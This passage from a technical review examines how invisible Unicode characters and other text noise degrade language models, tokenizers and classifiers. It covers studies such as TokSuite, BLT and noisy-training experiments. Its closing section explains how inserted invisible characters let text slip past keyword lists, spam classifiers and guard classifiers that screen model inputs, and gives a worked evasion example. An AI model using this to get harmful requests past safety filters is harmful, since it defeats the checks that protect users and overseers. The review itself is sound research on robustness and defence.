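| About 90 words | 28.9 | 2.1 | 61.4 |
| About 210 words | 5.2 | 0.6 | 59.1 |

Adding the longest story to clean text reduced accuracy from 94.1% to 93.2%. With one selector per character, adding the same story reduced it by 38 points. The extra words had little effect by themselves, but each one added more selectors. Accuracy on text with typos rose when the story was added, for reasons that aren't clear.

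Shuffling may also have this effect. When every word was shuffled, accuracy fell from 40.7% to about 1% with any of the stories, although the paper describes shuffled text as unaffected by length. The drop could be an error in the table, since the same table gives a clean score of 3.5% for the middle story, where 93.5% would fit the pattern.

This test covered only Qwen3-30B in non-thinking mode. If stronger models follow the same pattern, their GSM8K scores overestimate how well they would read a full page with a selector after every character.

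### Rewriting the problem first

Models sometimes write out a clean copy of a garbled problem before answering it. Zhuo and colleagues sorted Qwen3-30B's answers by whether they contained a correct clean copy of the problem, a flawed copy or no copy. They also tested two kinds of help. One was an instruction that warned of invisible, meaningless characters and asked the model to remove them before answering. The other was a worked example with a clean copy of the problem.

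These are the results with one selector per character:

| Help | Correct copy | Flawed copy | No copy | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 44.9% | 32.7% | 43.4% |
| Instruction | 82.2% | 17.2% | 0.5% | 66.0% |
| One example | 87.5% | 12.4% | 0.1% | 78.8% |

Without help, the model solved 93% of the problems it had copied correctly, 28% of those it had copied with errors and 33% of those it hadn't copied. Attempting a copy was therefore associated with higher accuracy only when the copy was correct. This association is partly circular, because a model that writes a correct copy has already managed to read the problem.

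The effect of the instruction and the example is better evidence, because the researchers changed only the prompt. But the instruction also tells the model what is wrong with the text, which might help even without rewriting. A useful control would warn the model about the characters but tell it not to write a clean copy. Zhuo and colleagues report a no-copy condition for typos and shuffled letters, but not for selectors. With letters shuffled in 30% of words, Qwen3-30B scored 76.0% when it had to rewrite the problem and 68.8% when it was told not to, a much smaller difference than the instruction made for invisible characters.

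The categories are also imprecise. Qwen3-30B sorted its own answers, and an answer that translated the problem without first copying it counted as having no copy. Because Qwen received its instructions in Chinese and the problems in English, some answers in that group may contain an accurate Chinese translation of the problem.

The example made an even larger difference for Llama-3.1-70B:

| Help | 1 per character | 2 per character | 3 per character |
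|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Instruction | 16.2% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| One example | 50.8% | 3.3% | 1.0% |

Without help, Llama went straight to a solution in 95% of its answers. A single example increased its score fivefold, which means that much of its original failure can't have come from a complete inability to read the text. A low score on a noisy text can mean that the model has the information but doesn't use it in its response.

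Even with an example, Qwen3-30B solved just 8.5% of the problems when there were three selectors per character. It wrote a clean copy almost every time, but only 5.6% of the copies were correct. In one sample answer from the study, a robe that needs bolts of fibre became a robot with coloured balls, so the maths that followed, even if sensible, was for a different problem.

### Evidence that models remove noise internally

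A model has to recognise the words before it can write a clean copy of them, so it must do some of the clean-up inside its layers. Zhuo and colleagues call this implicit denoising and offer three pieces of evidence for it.

When Qwen3-30B rewrites a problem, it produces whole words or large pieces of words. For example, if the input contains "t", "h" and "e" with noise between them, it writes "the" as one token. It did this even when the worked example contained a clean copy split into single characters. The model therefore doesn't need to write out the letters one at a time to remove the noise. But this is only weak evidence about how it identifies the word, because an internal procedure that skips selectors one by one could produce the same output.

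The researchers also found that some attention heads, the separate units within each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens, focused mostly on the ordinary characters and gave little weight to the selectors, as one would expect from a model that filters out noise. However, the published attention map is for Qwen3-14B with three selectors per character, where the model solved 0.3% of the problems, so this focus is clearly not enough to understand the text. Comparing attention on solved and failed problems would have been more informative.

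The third piece of evidence concerns the hidden-state vectors. At the end of each complete word, the researchers compared the hidden states for the clean text with those for the noisy text. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If *h*ₗ and *h′*ₗ are the two vectors in layer *l* of a model with *L* layers, the average is

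S = (1 / (L − 1)) × Σ cos(hₗ, h′ₗ), over all layers except the last

Average accuracy fell as the text became longer. Zhuo and colleagues argue that a fixed rule for removing noise would work equally well however much of the same noise there was, so the model must be using something less reliable. Their explanation fits the decline, but the model could also be applying a fixed rule imperfectly, with small errors building up over longer texts.

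None of these tests changes the model's internal computation to see whether its answers get worse. Yang and colleagues did this by removing the recovered words, but only for clean text. Repeating their experiment with selectors would show whether the model reassembles words the same way when other tokens separate the letters.

Models may also work out some words from context. Moffett and Dhingra note in *Close or Cloze?* that it is unclear when models recover the original text and when they rely on the words around it. They propose testing this by having the model restore altered words, much like a spellchecker. GSM8K can't separate the two, because a model that recognises the numbers and a few nouns may be able to guess the rest of the problem. The problems have also been public since 2021, so a model may have seen some of them in training and recognise them from fragments.

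### Tests on newer models

The newest models in the study are Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, both from 2025. No published work seems to have independently replicated the experiment on the original models or extended it to frontier models released in 2026. DeepSeek-Reasoner's strong results make it plausible that newer reasoning models would do well, but this is a guess. Two models with nearly equal scores on clean text can differ by almost 80 points once the selectors are inserted.

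Several studies from 2026 test related changes:

| Study | What it tests |
|---|---|
| *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) | Six kinds of character, word and token changes, none of which inserts invisible characters |
| *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) | Different splits of the same text, compared with typos |
| *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) | Maths problems in transformed text, with the rule for decoding it |
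| *perturber* (2026) | A catalogue of text changes that includes controls for text direction |

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* resembles the instruction experiment because in both, the model learns what was done to the text. *perturber* lists twelve cases in which a small edit led a model to a wrong answer. These cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often.

The figures from Zhuo and colleagues also don't show how one selector per word or per sentence would affect accuracy. The lightest treatment in their main experiment doubles the number of characters, and a careless copy and paste would normally add far fewer. They ran the DeepSeek models and Qwen3-235B through the developers' online services, so they couldn't check whether the services changed the text before it reached the model.

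### Deliberate use in exams and on web pages

Zhuo and colleagues suggest that teachers could put invisible characters into online exam questions to discourage students from pasting them into a chatbot. The questions would still look normal. The researchers describe this as an obstacle that is easy to add but not a complete barrier, and their results support that description. With three selectors per character, Qwen3-30B was nearly useless, but DeepSeek-Reasoner still solved 70.6% of the problems. A student could also retype a question or send a picture of it. The characters may also cause trouble for honest students, especially those who use a screen reader.

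*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) pursues the same goal with lookalike letters. It assumes a "lazy student" who copies the whole assignment unchanged. In early trials, models still solved problems with nearly every character altered. The researchers therefore looked for a few characters they could replace to mislead a model without a student noticing.

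Invisible characters can also help detect cheating after it has happened. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) proposes hiding Unicode tag characters in assignment briefs so that an instructor can recognise answers pasted from a model. This works only if the model can read the hidden characters and they affect its answer, whereas deterrence relies on the model being unable to read the text. Removing the invisible characters before the text reaches the model defeats both methods.

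Publishers could use invisible characters against automated crawlers. *Out of Sight* (Wang, 2026) proposes a system called CAPE to protect text that AI agents collect from the web. Agents often summarize long pages to save space in their context windows, and CAPE searches for the invisible strings and positions that make those summaries lose the most information. Zhuo and colleagues, by contrast, spread random selectors evenly through the text. In tests with two agent systems, LangGraph and GitHub Copilot, the protected text reduced accuracy on later tasks by up to 59.7%.

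Wang assumes that the crawler passes the text to the summarizer without thorough cleaning. That may be true if the crawler's operator doesn't expect such characters, but an operator who did could easily remove them, at least from English pages. A publisher would also have to accept side effects, since search engines and translation tools would receive the altered text. CAPE is a research prototype, and Wang's results don't show that publishers have adopted the technique.

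## How tokenizer design and training change the sensitivity

Comparing the scores of finished models such as Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 can't show how much the tokenizer affects sensitivity to invisible characters, because the models also differ in size, training text and fine-tuning. *TokSuite* (ICML 2026) isolates the tokenizer's effect by training fourteen models that are otherwise alike. In its Farsi (Persian) tests, models using the two tokenizers that remove or replace zero-width characters lost less accuracy than average, though one benefited much more than the other. Reading text as bytes gave no protection in the Farsi tests. Models trained on noisy text or unusual token splits also usually handle them better.

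### Fourteen models with different tokenizers

Each model has about one billion parameters, not counting its embedding table, and follows the Llama 3.2 design. The researchers trained each one on about 100 billion tokens, 40 billion of them in English and 15 billion each in Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. They combined the fourteen vocabularies into one list and gave each entry a single random starting vector, so a token such as "window" began training with the same vector in every model that has it. All fourteen are base models, without instruction tuning.

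The same number of tokens covers different amounts of text depending on the tokenizer. The model with ByT5's tokenizer, which uses one token per byte, was trained on 100 gigabytes, while the one with XGLM's tokenizer was trained on 477. To check whether this difference affected the results, the researchers retrained four of the models on identical text. The average accuracy drops changed by at most 0.03, but the model with ByT5's tokenizer wasn't among the four.

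The main test has 40 simple four-option questions in each language, such as "The capital of France is". Native speakers edited the questions to include typos, wrong accents, stray characters and other irregularities. The model's answer is the option it assigns the highest probability, adjusted for length.

The results are relative accuracy drops, which measure how much of its clean accuracy a model loses:

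drop = (A_clean − A_edited) / A_clean

XGLM, for example, answered 80% of the clean Farsi questions correctly and 65% of those with zero-width characters. Its drop is (0.80 − 0.65) / 0.80, or about 0.19. A negative drop means the model did better on the edited questions.

### Zero-width characters in Farsi and Chinese

The published drops in Farsi match whole numbers of questions out of 40, so they can be converted back into correct answers:

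| Tokenizer | Correct, clean Farsi | Correct, with zero-width characters | Drop in Farsi | Drop in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 32 | 29 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| BLOOM | 30 | 25 | 0.17 | −0.07 |
| TokenMonster | 28 | 23 | 0.18 | −0.06 |
| XGLM | 32 | 26 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Phi-3 | 33 | 26 | 0.21 | −0.06 |
| GPT-2 | 31 | 24 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 23 | 0.23 | −0.03 |
| Aya | 31 | 24 | 0.23 | −0.14 |
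| Gemma 2 | 30 | 22 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Tekken | 34 | 24 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.2 | 30 | 21 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Comma | 31 | 21 | 0.32 | −0.07 |
| ByT5 | 31 | 21 | 0.32 | −0.11 |
| Qwen 3 | 34 | 21 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Average | | | 0.24 | −0.01 |

All fourteen models did worse in Farsi, but in Chinese seven improved, six did worse and one stayed the same. *TokSuite* attributes the damage in Farsi to the language's use of both spaces and zero-width characters. A misplaced zero-width character can blur the boundaries between words and change how letters connect. Chinese has no spaces between words and no connected letters, and many of its words are only one or two characters long, so an inserted character is more likely to fall between words than to split one.

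mBERT and XGLM, which remove or replace zero-width characters, had an average drop of 0.14 in Farsi, compared with 0.26 for the other twelve, but mBERT accounts for most of that advantage. XGLM lost six questions, one more than BLOOM and TokenMonster, which keep the characters. XGLM probably replaces a zero-width space with an ordinary one, so the word stays split.

mBERT deletes the characters instead. In Chinese, its score didn't change, as one would expect if deletion restored the original questions. In Farsi it still lost three, so some of the edited questions probably differ from the originals in a way that deletion can't undo. For example, if an edit put a zero-width character in place of an ordinary space, deleting it would run two words together.

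ByT5 lost ten questions, which is more surprising. Its tokens are single bytes, so an inserted character adds noise tokens but can't fragment a word any further. This result suggests that fragmentation isn't the main problem.

One explanation is that the noise itself causes most of the harm, as it did in the experiments with variation selectors. Another is specific to Farsi, where correct spelling includes zero-width non-joiners. A model that keeps them can learn that they mark a division inside a word. Misplaced ones would then mislead the model rather than act as meaningless noise, and ByT5 receives all of them.

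The ByT5 model was also trained on less Farsi text. Its tokenizer uses 7.7 tokens for an average Farsi word, compared with 1.9 for GPT-4o's, so 15 billion tokens covered only about a quarter as many words. But this can't be the whole explanation, since ByT5 performed about as well as the others on clean Farsi.

The pre-tokenization pattern may also affect sensitivity. Qwen 3, Comma and Llama 3.2 use GPT-4's pattern, which keeps a single format character in the same chunk as the letters after it, and their drops averaged 0.33. GPT-2 and Aya, whose pattern separates the character from the letters, both had a drop of 0.23. However, GPT-4o's drop was also 0.23, even though its pattern handles format characters the same way as GPT-4's.

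With only 40 questions, small differences between tokenizers mean little. A score of around 60% has a standard error of nearly 8 percentage points, or about three questions, and the numbers of questions mBERT and XGLM lost differ by no more than that. The finding that zero-width characters are harmful in Farsi is stronger because it holds for every model, but the models all answered the same 40 questions, so their results are not independent.

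The study doesn't test zero-width characters in English, where they have no role in spelling. Its English results in the same category are for homoglyphs, which lowered accuracy by 0.11 on average. It also doesn't report how many zero-width characters each edited question contains, so its results are hard to compare with those of Zhuo and colleagues, who inserted at least one after every character.

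### Decorative letters

Normalization has a much larger effect on decorative letters, such as circled letters or the full-width forms used in East Asian text. These letters lowered accuracy more than any other kind of edit, with an average drop of 0.53. XGLM's drop was only 0.11, because NFKC converts many of these characters to ordinary letters before tokenization.

A more detailed breakdown shows where this protection ends:

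| Style of the English text | XGLM | Average of all 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Full-width letters | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Script letters | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| Double-struck letters | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| Circled and other enclosed letters | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Added diacritics | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Upside-down letters | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Spaces between letters | 0.61 | 0.64 |

NFKC has rules for the first four styles but not for the last three. XGLM had the largest drop of any model on upside-down text, so its low score on circled letters comes from the normalization rules rather than a general ability to recognise altered words.

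ByT5 had a drop of 0.53, the same as the average. Its byte vocabulary can represent every decorative letter, but the bytes don't show which ordinary letter each one resembles. An ordinary "a" is the single byte 61, while a circled "a" is the three bytes E2 93 90. A model has to learn the connection from text that contains both.

### How much the choice of tokenizer matters overall

Averaged over all types of edits, thirteen of the fourteen tokenizers had drops between 0.22 and 0.27. Training the Llama 3.2 model from three different random starting points gave drops of 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27, so differences of this size between tokenizers may reflect random variation between training runs. *TokSuite* reports that most of the differences it discusses are statistically significant, but its tests measure uncertainty from the choice of questions, not from training.

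TokenMonster is the exception, with an average drop of 0.17. It has only 32,000 tokens, and its developer built the vocabulary from English text. The researchers suggest it does well because it represents the same word more consistently. For example, many tokenizers have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a space before it, and TokenMonster avoids this.

The size of TokenMonster's advantage depends partly on how the study measures it. TokenMonster also had the lowest accuracy on clean questions, 76% compared with an average of 84%. Multiplying each accuracy by the share retained after editing gives about 63% on edited questions for TokenMonster and 64% for the average model. This estimate is rough because the averages combine tests of different sizes, but it suggests that TokenMonster lost less mainly because its accuracy was lower to begin with.

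### Why the findings on model size differ

*TokSuite* also compares three sizes of the Llama 3.2 model, which the researchers trained themselves:

| Type of edit | 300 million parameters | 1 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all types | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Noise in English | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Noise in other languages | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Decorative letters | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

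The researchers conclude from the averages that model size matters little, but Zhuo and colleagues found that larger models generally handled inserted selectors much better. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the average obscures a clear improvement on noise such as typos. The drop for this noise roughly halved from the smallest model to the largest, in both English and the other languages. Size made no difference to the drop for decorative letters, which a larger model can recognise only if its training text shows what they stand for.

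The studies also differ in three other ways:

- **Task.** The questions in *TokSuite* ask for simple facts and offer four answers, so a model that recognises only "capital" and "France" can still choose Paris. In a maths problem, misreading one number usually makes the answer wrong.
- **Dose.** The native speakers made edits like those in everyday text. Zhuo and colleagues at least doubled the number of characters.
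- **Training.** The models in *TokSuite* are base models trained on about 100 billion tokens. Those in the other study came from commercial developers, who trained them on far more text and then fine-tuned them. Larger commercial models may also differ from smaller ones in their training, so their results don't isolate size.

Results for commercial models suggest that training matters a lot. The researchers' model with Qwen 3's tokenizer had an average drop of 0.26. Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B base model, which uses the same tokenizer, had a drop of 0.17, and the 8-billion-parameter version had a drop of 0.11. The difference between 0.26 and 0.11 is larger than that between the best and worst of the fourteen tokenizers. *TokSuite* nevertheless concludes that tokenizer design is the dominant factor. That conclusion fits the results for some types of edits, especially decorative letters, better than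 it fits the averages.

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured changes in next-token predictions rather than accuracy. They replaced 10% of the characters in a text with random ones and compared the predictions of 18 language models before and after. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and about 0.69 when they have nothing in common. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, the divergence rose from 0.31 at 3 billion parameters to 0.36 at 72 billion, so the larger model's predictions changed more.

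This doesn't mean the larger model was worse at interpreting the text. If a model gives the next word a high probability in the clean text and a lower one in the noisy text, its probabilities change a lot even if the same word remains the most likely. The change is smaller for a model whose probabilities were already spread across many words in the clean text. Accuracy is the better measure for someone who only needs correct answers.

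### Measuring the change in the token sequence

Tao and colleagues also measured how much a change to the text alters its tokens. Their token-edit distance is the smallest number of single-token insertions, deletions and replacements that turns the clean sequence *t* into the noisy sequence *t′*, divided by the length of the clean sequence:

D = Lev(t, t′) / |t|

"Lev" stands for Levenshtein distance, which is this count of edits. Suppose "the lower window" is three tokens, and an invisible character X splits "lower" into "low", X and "er". Turning the clean sequence into the new one takes one replacement and two insertions, so D = 3/3 = 1. Deleting the word "lower" is only one edit, so D = 1/3.

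The researchers compared replacing 10% of characters with deleting 10% of words:

| Tokenizer | 10% of words deleted | 10% of characters replaced | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordPiece (MiniLM, BGE) | 0.09 | 0.72 | 7.8 |
| SentencePiece (GTR-T5) | 0.09 | 0.86 | 9.8 |
| Byte-pair encoding (GPT-2) | 0.11 | 0.71 | 6.8 |
| Byte-pair encoding (Qwen2.5) | 0.11 | 0.66 | 6.2 |
| Byte-pair encoding (Llama) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 6.6 |

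(They calculated the ratios before rounding the distances.)

Character edits therefore changed the token sequence about six to ten times as much as word deletions did at the same rate. Much of this difference arises because replacing 10% of characters affects far more than 10% of words. A five-letter word, for example, has a 41% chance of containing at least one replaced character (1 − 0.9⁵). The gap per edit is smaller, since one character replacement changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens and one word deletion changed 1.0 to 1.7.

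Tao and colleagues didn't test invisible characters, but their distance measure can be used to compare how much different perturbations change a token sequence. The lightest treatment in the main experiment by Zhuo and colleagues adds a single-token selector after every character, which lengthens an English text of about 100 tokens to 800. That takes at least 700 token insertions, so the distance is at least 7, roughly ten times what Tao and colleagues measured for 10% character noise.

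Sensitivity also depends on how the edits are distributed. Grouping the same share of corrupted characters into longer runs reduced the distance from 0.73 with single characters to 0.36 with runs of twelve, because fewer words were damaged. Invisible characters should behave similarly, since ten zero-width spaces scattered through a sentence can split ten words, while ten together inside one word split only that word.

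To test whether tokenization causes the damage, the researchers trained four models in the same way to measure sentence similarity. Three use subword tokens, and the fourth, Google's CANINE, reads single characters. When 10% of characters were replaced, CANINE retained 70% of its performance on clean text, and the others retained 49% to 55%. When 10% of words were missing, all four retained 85% to 90%, so reading characters helped specifically with character noise. CANINE still lost 30% under character replacement because a replaced letter is gone however the model reads the text. Invisible insertions leave every letter in place, so this test may underestimate how well a character-level model would handle them.

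Token-edit distance doesn't fully predict how much an edit affects the model. Tao and colleagues found that, at the same distance, edits to whole words changed the model's representation of a sentence about three times as much as character edits. Deleting a word removes part of the meaning, while a misspelled word may remain recognisable.

### Training on noisy text

A developer can also make a model less sensitive by training it on noisy text. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on two classification tasks. In one version of each run, they replaced characters in some of the training texts but kept the correct answers. The table shows accuracy after ordinary and noisy fine-tuning:

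| Model and task | Clean text | 10% of characters replaced | 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, news topics | 67% → 68% | 67% → 69% | 46% → 59% |
| 1.5 billion, film reviews | 90% → 87% | 79% → 77% | 57% → 62% |
| 7 billion, news topics | 76% → 72% | 76% → 73% | 61% → 66% |
| 7 billion, film reviews | 91% → 91% | 83% → 88% | 55% → 74% |

Noisy training improved accuracy in all four runs when 30% of the characters were wrong. The largest gain was 19 points, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. After ordinary training, the model scored 55% on that task, little better than guessing.

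The researchers' claim that noisy training preserves clean accuracy is true of only two of the four runs. In the other two, clean accuracy fell by three and four points, and so did accuracy with light noise. Developers whose users mostly send clean text might not want to use noisy training.

In another experiment, the researchers continued training several language models on noisy text without targeting a particular task. With 10% of characters replaced, the average divergence between predictions on clean and noisy text fell from 0.30 to 0.17. It fell by the same amount when they deleted words from the training text instead of replacing characters. The benefit may therefore come from learning to rely less on any single token rather than from practice with misspelled words.

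The training method also matters. Fine-tuning the last four layers of an existing model on noisy text seemed to make it more robust, but its task accuracy fell to almost zero. With a learning rate one tenth as high, the model kept its accuracy on clean text but gained only 5 to 8 points on noisy film reviews.

None of these experiments used invisible characters in training. The same method could apply to them, and the data would be easy to create because a program can insert zero-width spaces into a question without changing the correct answer. But a model that learns to ignore every zero-width character might also ignore the ones that Farsi spelling requires. Including correctly spelled Farsi in the training data might reduce that risk.

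### Training on different splits of the same word

During training, a developer can vary how the tokenizer splits the same text, a method called subword regularization. "Lower" is sometimes one token and sometimes "low" and "er", and the model learns to treat the two splits alike. After training, the tokenizer produces its normal splits, so the method doesn't make the model slower or more expensive to run.

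*BPE-Dropout* (2019) introduced a simple version for byte-pair encoding. Each time the tokenizer encodes a word during training, it does the following:

1. Find every pair of neighbouring units that the merge table allows it to join.
2. Ignore each of these possible merges with a fixed probability *p*.
3. Of the merges that remain, apply the one that tokenizer training learned first.
4. Repeat from step 1 until no merge remains.

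With *p* = 0, this is ordinary encoding, and with *p* = 1, no merge ever happens. The table shows the possible results for "lower" with the four merges from the earlier example (l + o, lo + w, e + r and low + er) and *p* = 0.1:

| Tokens | Probability |
|---|---|
| lower | 78.7% |
| low, er | 8.7% |
| low, e, r | 8.1% |
| lo, w, er | 1.6% |
| l, o, w, e, r | 1.0% |
| lo, w, e, r | 0.9% |
| l, o, w, er | 0.9% |

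The model therefore trains on "low" and "er" in about one of every eleven occurrences of "lower", the same pieces that an invisible character after the "w" would leave. The method also trains the model on intermediate units such as "safeguar", which ordinary encoding almost never produces. Skipping the final merge leaves "safeguar" and "d" as separate tokens, so training can improve the vectors of both.

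Unigram tokenizers already assign a probability to each split, so the training program can choose splits at random according to those probabilities. An exponent α controls how varied the choices are:

P(split i) = Pᵢ^α / Σⱼ Pⱼ^α

Here Pᵢ is the product of the token probabilities in split *i*. In the earlier Unigram example, "lower" had a probability of 10⁻⁴, "low" plus "er" 10⁻⁵, "lo" plus "wer" 10⁻⁷, and "lo" plus "w" plus "er" 10⁻⁸. If the program chooses among these four with α = 1, it keeps the whole word 90.8% of the time. With α = 0.5, it keeps the whole word 73.6% of the time and chooses "low" plus "er" 23.3% of the time.

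*MaxMatch-Dropout* (2022) adapts the idea to WordPiece by randomly ignoring vocabulary entries. If "lower" is ignored, the tokenizer takes the next longest match, "low", and then matches the rest of the word. StochasTok, a more recent method, starts from the normal tokens and repeatedly splits a randomly chosen one into two smaller tokens. It needs only the finished vocabulary, so it works with any tokenizer.

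The evidence that such training helps with unusual splits is fairly consistent. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, random splits reduced the accuracy of a normally trained one-billion-parameter Llama model by 29.8%. After fine-tuning with enough random splitting, the model's accuracy on word puzzles, such as counting letters, stayed almost constant however finely the researchers split the test questions. Its accuracy on normal tokens didn't fall.

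Examples in the prompt have a similar but weaker effect. The same study gave an eight-billion-parameter Llama model ten solved word puzzles, followed by a new one written in unusual tokens. The model scored 72.3% when the examples used normal tokens and 80.7% when they used unusual tokens too. On six ordinary benchmarks, the gains ranged from almost nothing to about four points.

Random splits have also improved results on misspelled text and other languages. *BPE-Dropout* reports better translation and more robustness to noisy input. *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization* (2026) cites earlier work in which random splits, combined with a related training method, improved multilingual models by up to 2.5 points on a standard benchmark. But too much randomness is harmful. When *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024) tested dropout rates from 0 to 0.8 in further training of existing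 models, moderate rates stabilised performance, while high rates produced tokens too different from those the models had originally learned.

For invisible characters, these methods address only part of the problem. They teach a model to recognise "low" and "er" when the two tokens are adjacent, but an inserted character also puts extra tokens between them. Fragmentation alone accounted for only a small part of the losses that Zhuo and colleagues measured. Training on varied splits might help more with a single stray character, which adds only a few tokens. Training on both varied splits and text with inserted characters would cover both effects, but none of these studies tests that combination.

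### Models that read bytes

A model that reads bytes doesn't need a learned vocabulary, so nothing in its input depends on which words the tokenizer knows. Google's ByT5 showed in 2021 that such a model could match or outperform similar subword models on a range of tasks. (*TokSuite* uses only ByT5's way of encoding text, in a model with a different architecture.)

The main disadvantage is the extra computation. *TokSuite* measured an average of 4.4 tokens per English word for ByT5 and 1.2 for GPT-4o's tokenizer. The difference is larger in Farsi, where each letter takes two bytes. Most of the computation in a large transformer happens in the feed-forward layers, which run once for every token, so a plain byte model needs several times as much computation for the same text.

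Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, reduced this cost by grouping bytes into patches of varying length. Their model, BLT, works in four steps:

1. A small language model reads the text and estimates how uncertain the next byte is.
2. The program starts a new patch wherever that uncertainty exceeds a threshold.
3. A small encoder combines the bytes of each patch into one vector, and the large transformer processes these vectors.
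4. A small decoder turns the output back into bytes.

The measure of uncertainty is entropy. If *p(v)* is the small model's probability that the next byte is *v*, given all the bytes before it, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), over all 256 possible bytes

Entropy is usually high at the start of a word and low near the end. After "windo", a "w" is almost certain, so the large transformer doesn't need a separate step to predict it. Llama 3's tokens average 4.4 bytes, so with eight-byte patches, BLT's large transformer runs about 55% as often as Llama 3's. Pagnoni and colleagues report that BLT matched Llama 3 at up to 8 billion parameters with the same training compute. BLT could use up to 50% less computation when producing text, with small losses in quality.

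They also report that BLT is more robust to noisy input than models with tokenizers. Invisible characters can still affect it, however. After a zero-width space in the middle of "window", the small model's prediction of the next byte is probably uncertain, so a new patch is likely to start at the "d". This splits the word across patches, much as a tokenizer would split it across tokens.

The inserted character also affects BLT through the byte vectors. BLT adds to each byte's vector a vector for each sequence of three to eight bytes that ends at that byte. For the seven bytes after a zero-width space, at least one of these sequences includes part of that character, so the vectors for "d", "o" and "w" also change. ByT5's encoding doesn't have this problem, because each byte always has the same input vector.

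*TokSuite* compares the finished BLT model with others on its own questions:

| Type of edit | BLT, 1 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in English | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Noise in other languages | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Decorative letters | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Average of all types | 0.21 | 0.21 |

BLT did slightly better than the other model with English noise and worse with noise in other languages, and their averages are equal. The models differ in their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading bytes. The researchers note that BLT learns from its training text where to divide words, which is in effect a form of tokenization and may have similar weaknesses.

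Bolmo, a 2025 family of byte-level models, showed no clear advantage either. On English noise, the 1-billion-parameter version had a drop of 0.23, a larger drop than any of the fourteen models had, and the 7-billion-parameter version had a drop of 0.11. Neither the BLT nor the Bolmo results include a separate score for zero-width characters.

Byte probabilities can also be calculated from an existing token-based model without retraining it. When the researchers applied such a method to their Gemma 2 model, the average drop fell from 0.26 to 0.17, but clean accuracy also fell, from 86% to 65%. A rough calculation from these averages puts accuracy on edited questions at about 64% before the change and 54% after it, so the smaller drop didn't make the model more useful. The method also took several hours to process 40 questions, while the normal test took a few minutes.

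*Fast Byte Latent Transformer* (2026) continues the work on byte-level models. *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) tested another design on HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the most sensible of four endings to a passage. The test used clean text and five kinds of altered text, including deleted letters, repeated letters and random capitals. The new model averaged 29.00% and an ordinary transformer averaged 27.73%. Guessing would score 25%, so neither model could do much of the task even on clean text, and the difference is weak evidence of how a capable byte-level model would handle noise.

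## Effects on classifiers and safety filters

Many applications pair the language model with a filter that blocks spam, abuse or dangerous requests. The filter may be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a second language model. Invisible characters can make it miss text that the main model still understands. How often this happens depends largely on how the filter's software processes these characters before the classifier reads them, and some filters handle them better than the models they protect.

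### Why a filter can miss what the model understands

A guard classifier is a separate model that screens text going into or coming out of a language model. It is usually much smaller than the main model because it has to check every message quickly and with little compute. In tests by Zhuo and colleagues, smaller models generally coped much worse with inserted characters.

The filter also has its own tokenizer and normalization, so the filter and the main model can receive quite different tokens for the same string. The filter learned its task from a tiny set of labelled examples compared with the main model's training text, and few of them are likely to contain stray invisible characters.

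Many classifiers also have to decide in one pass. They turn the text into a single vector *h* and calculate a probability from it:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here *w* and *b* are values learned in training, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The filter blocks the text if *p* is above a threshold. The filter can't write out a clean copy of the text first, which helped Qwen3-30B a lot when Zhuo and colleagues prompted it to do so.

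Filtering is also more easily disrupted by unreadable words than chat is. A chatbot can often infer an unreadable word from the rest of the sentence, but a filter's decision may depend on one or two words. If those are unreadable, the rest of the sentence may look harmless. Researchers have reported that altered characters can get text past guard classifiers for this kind of reason.

### Keyword lists and word counts

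A keyword list is the simplest filter and the easiest to evade. If the list contains "prize", the program searches for those five code points in a row. An invisible character inserted inside the word interrupts the sequence, so the search misses it. Deleting the character before searching restores the match.

Older spam classifiers count words and give each one a weight. Suppose a classifier starts at −2.5, adds 1.5 for "claim", 2.0 for "prize" and 0.5 for "now", and flags any message that scores above zero. "Claim your prize now" scores 1.5, so the classifier flags it. If "prize" contains an invisible character, the classifier has no weight for the resulting string and ignores it. The score falls to −0.5, and the classifier no longer flags the message.

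Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, trained seven classifiers on text messages and measured how much spam each one caught before and after inserting invisible characters:

| Classifier | Clean spam caught | Spam with invisible characters caught |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 76.8% | 13.3% |
| Random forest | 61.7% | 7.1% |
| LightGBM | 62.8% | 6.6% |
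| CNN | 85.5% | 32.1% |
| fastText | 96.9% | 33.4% |
| LSTM | 93.9% | 72.2% |
| BERT | 99.0% | 94.9% |

The first three classifiers, which count words, did worst. They caught exactly the same share of spam when the researchers used homoglyphs instead. One would expect this if both changes turned the important words into unknown ones, leaving the classifier with its default answer.

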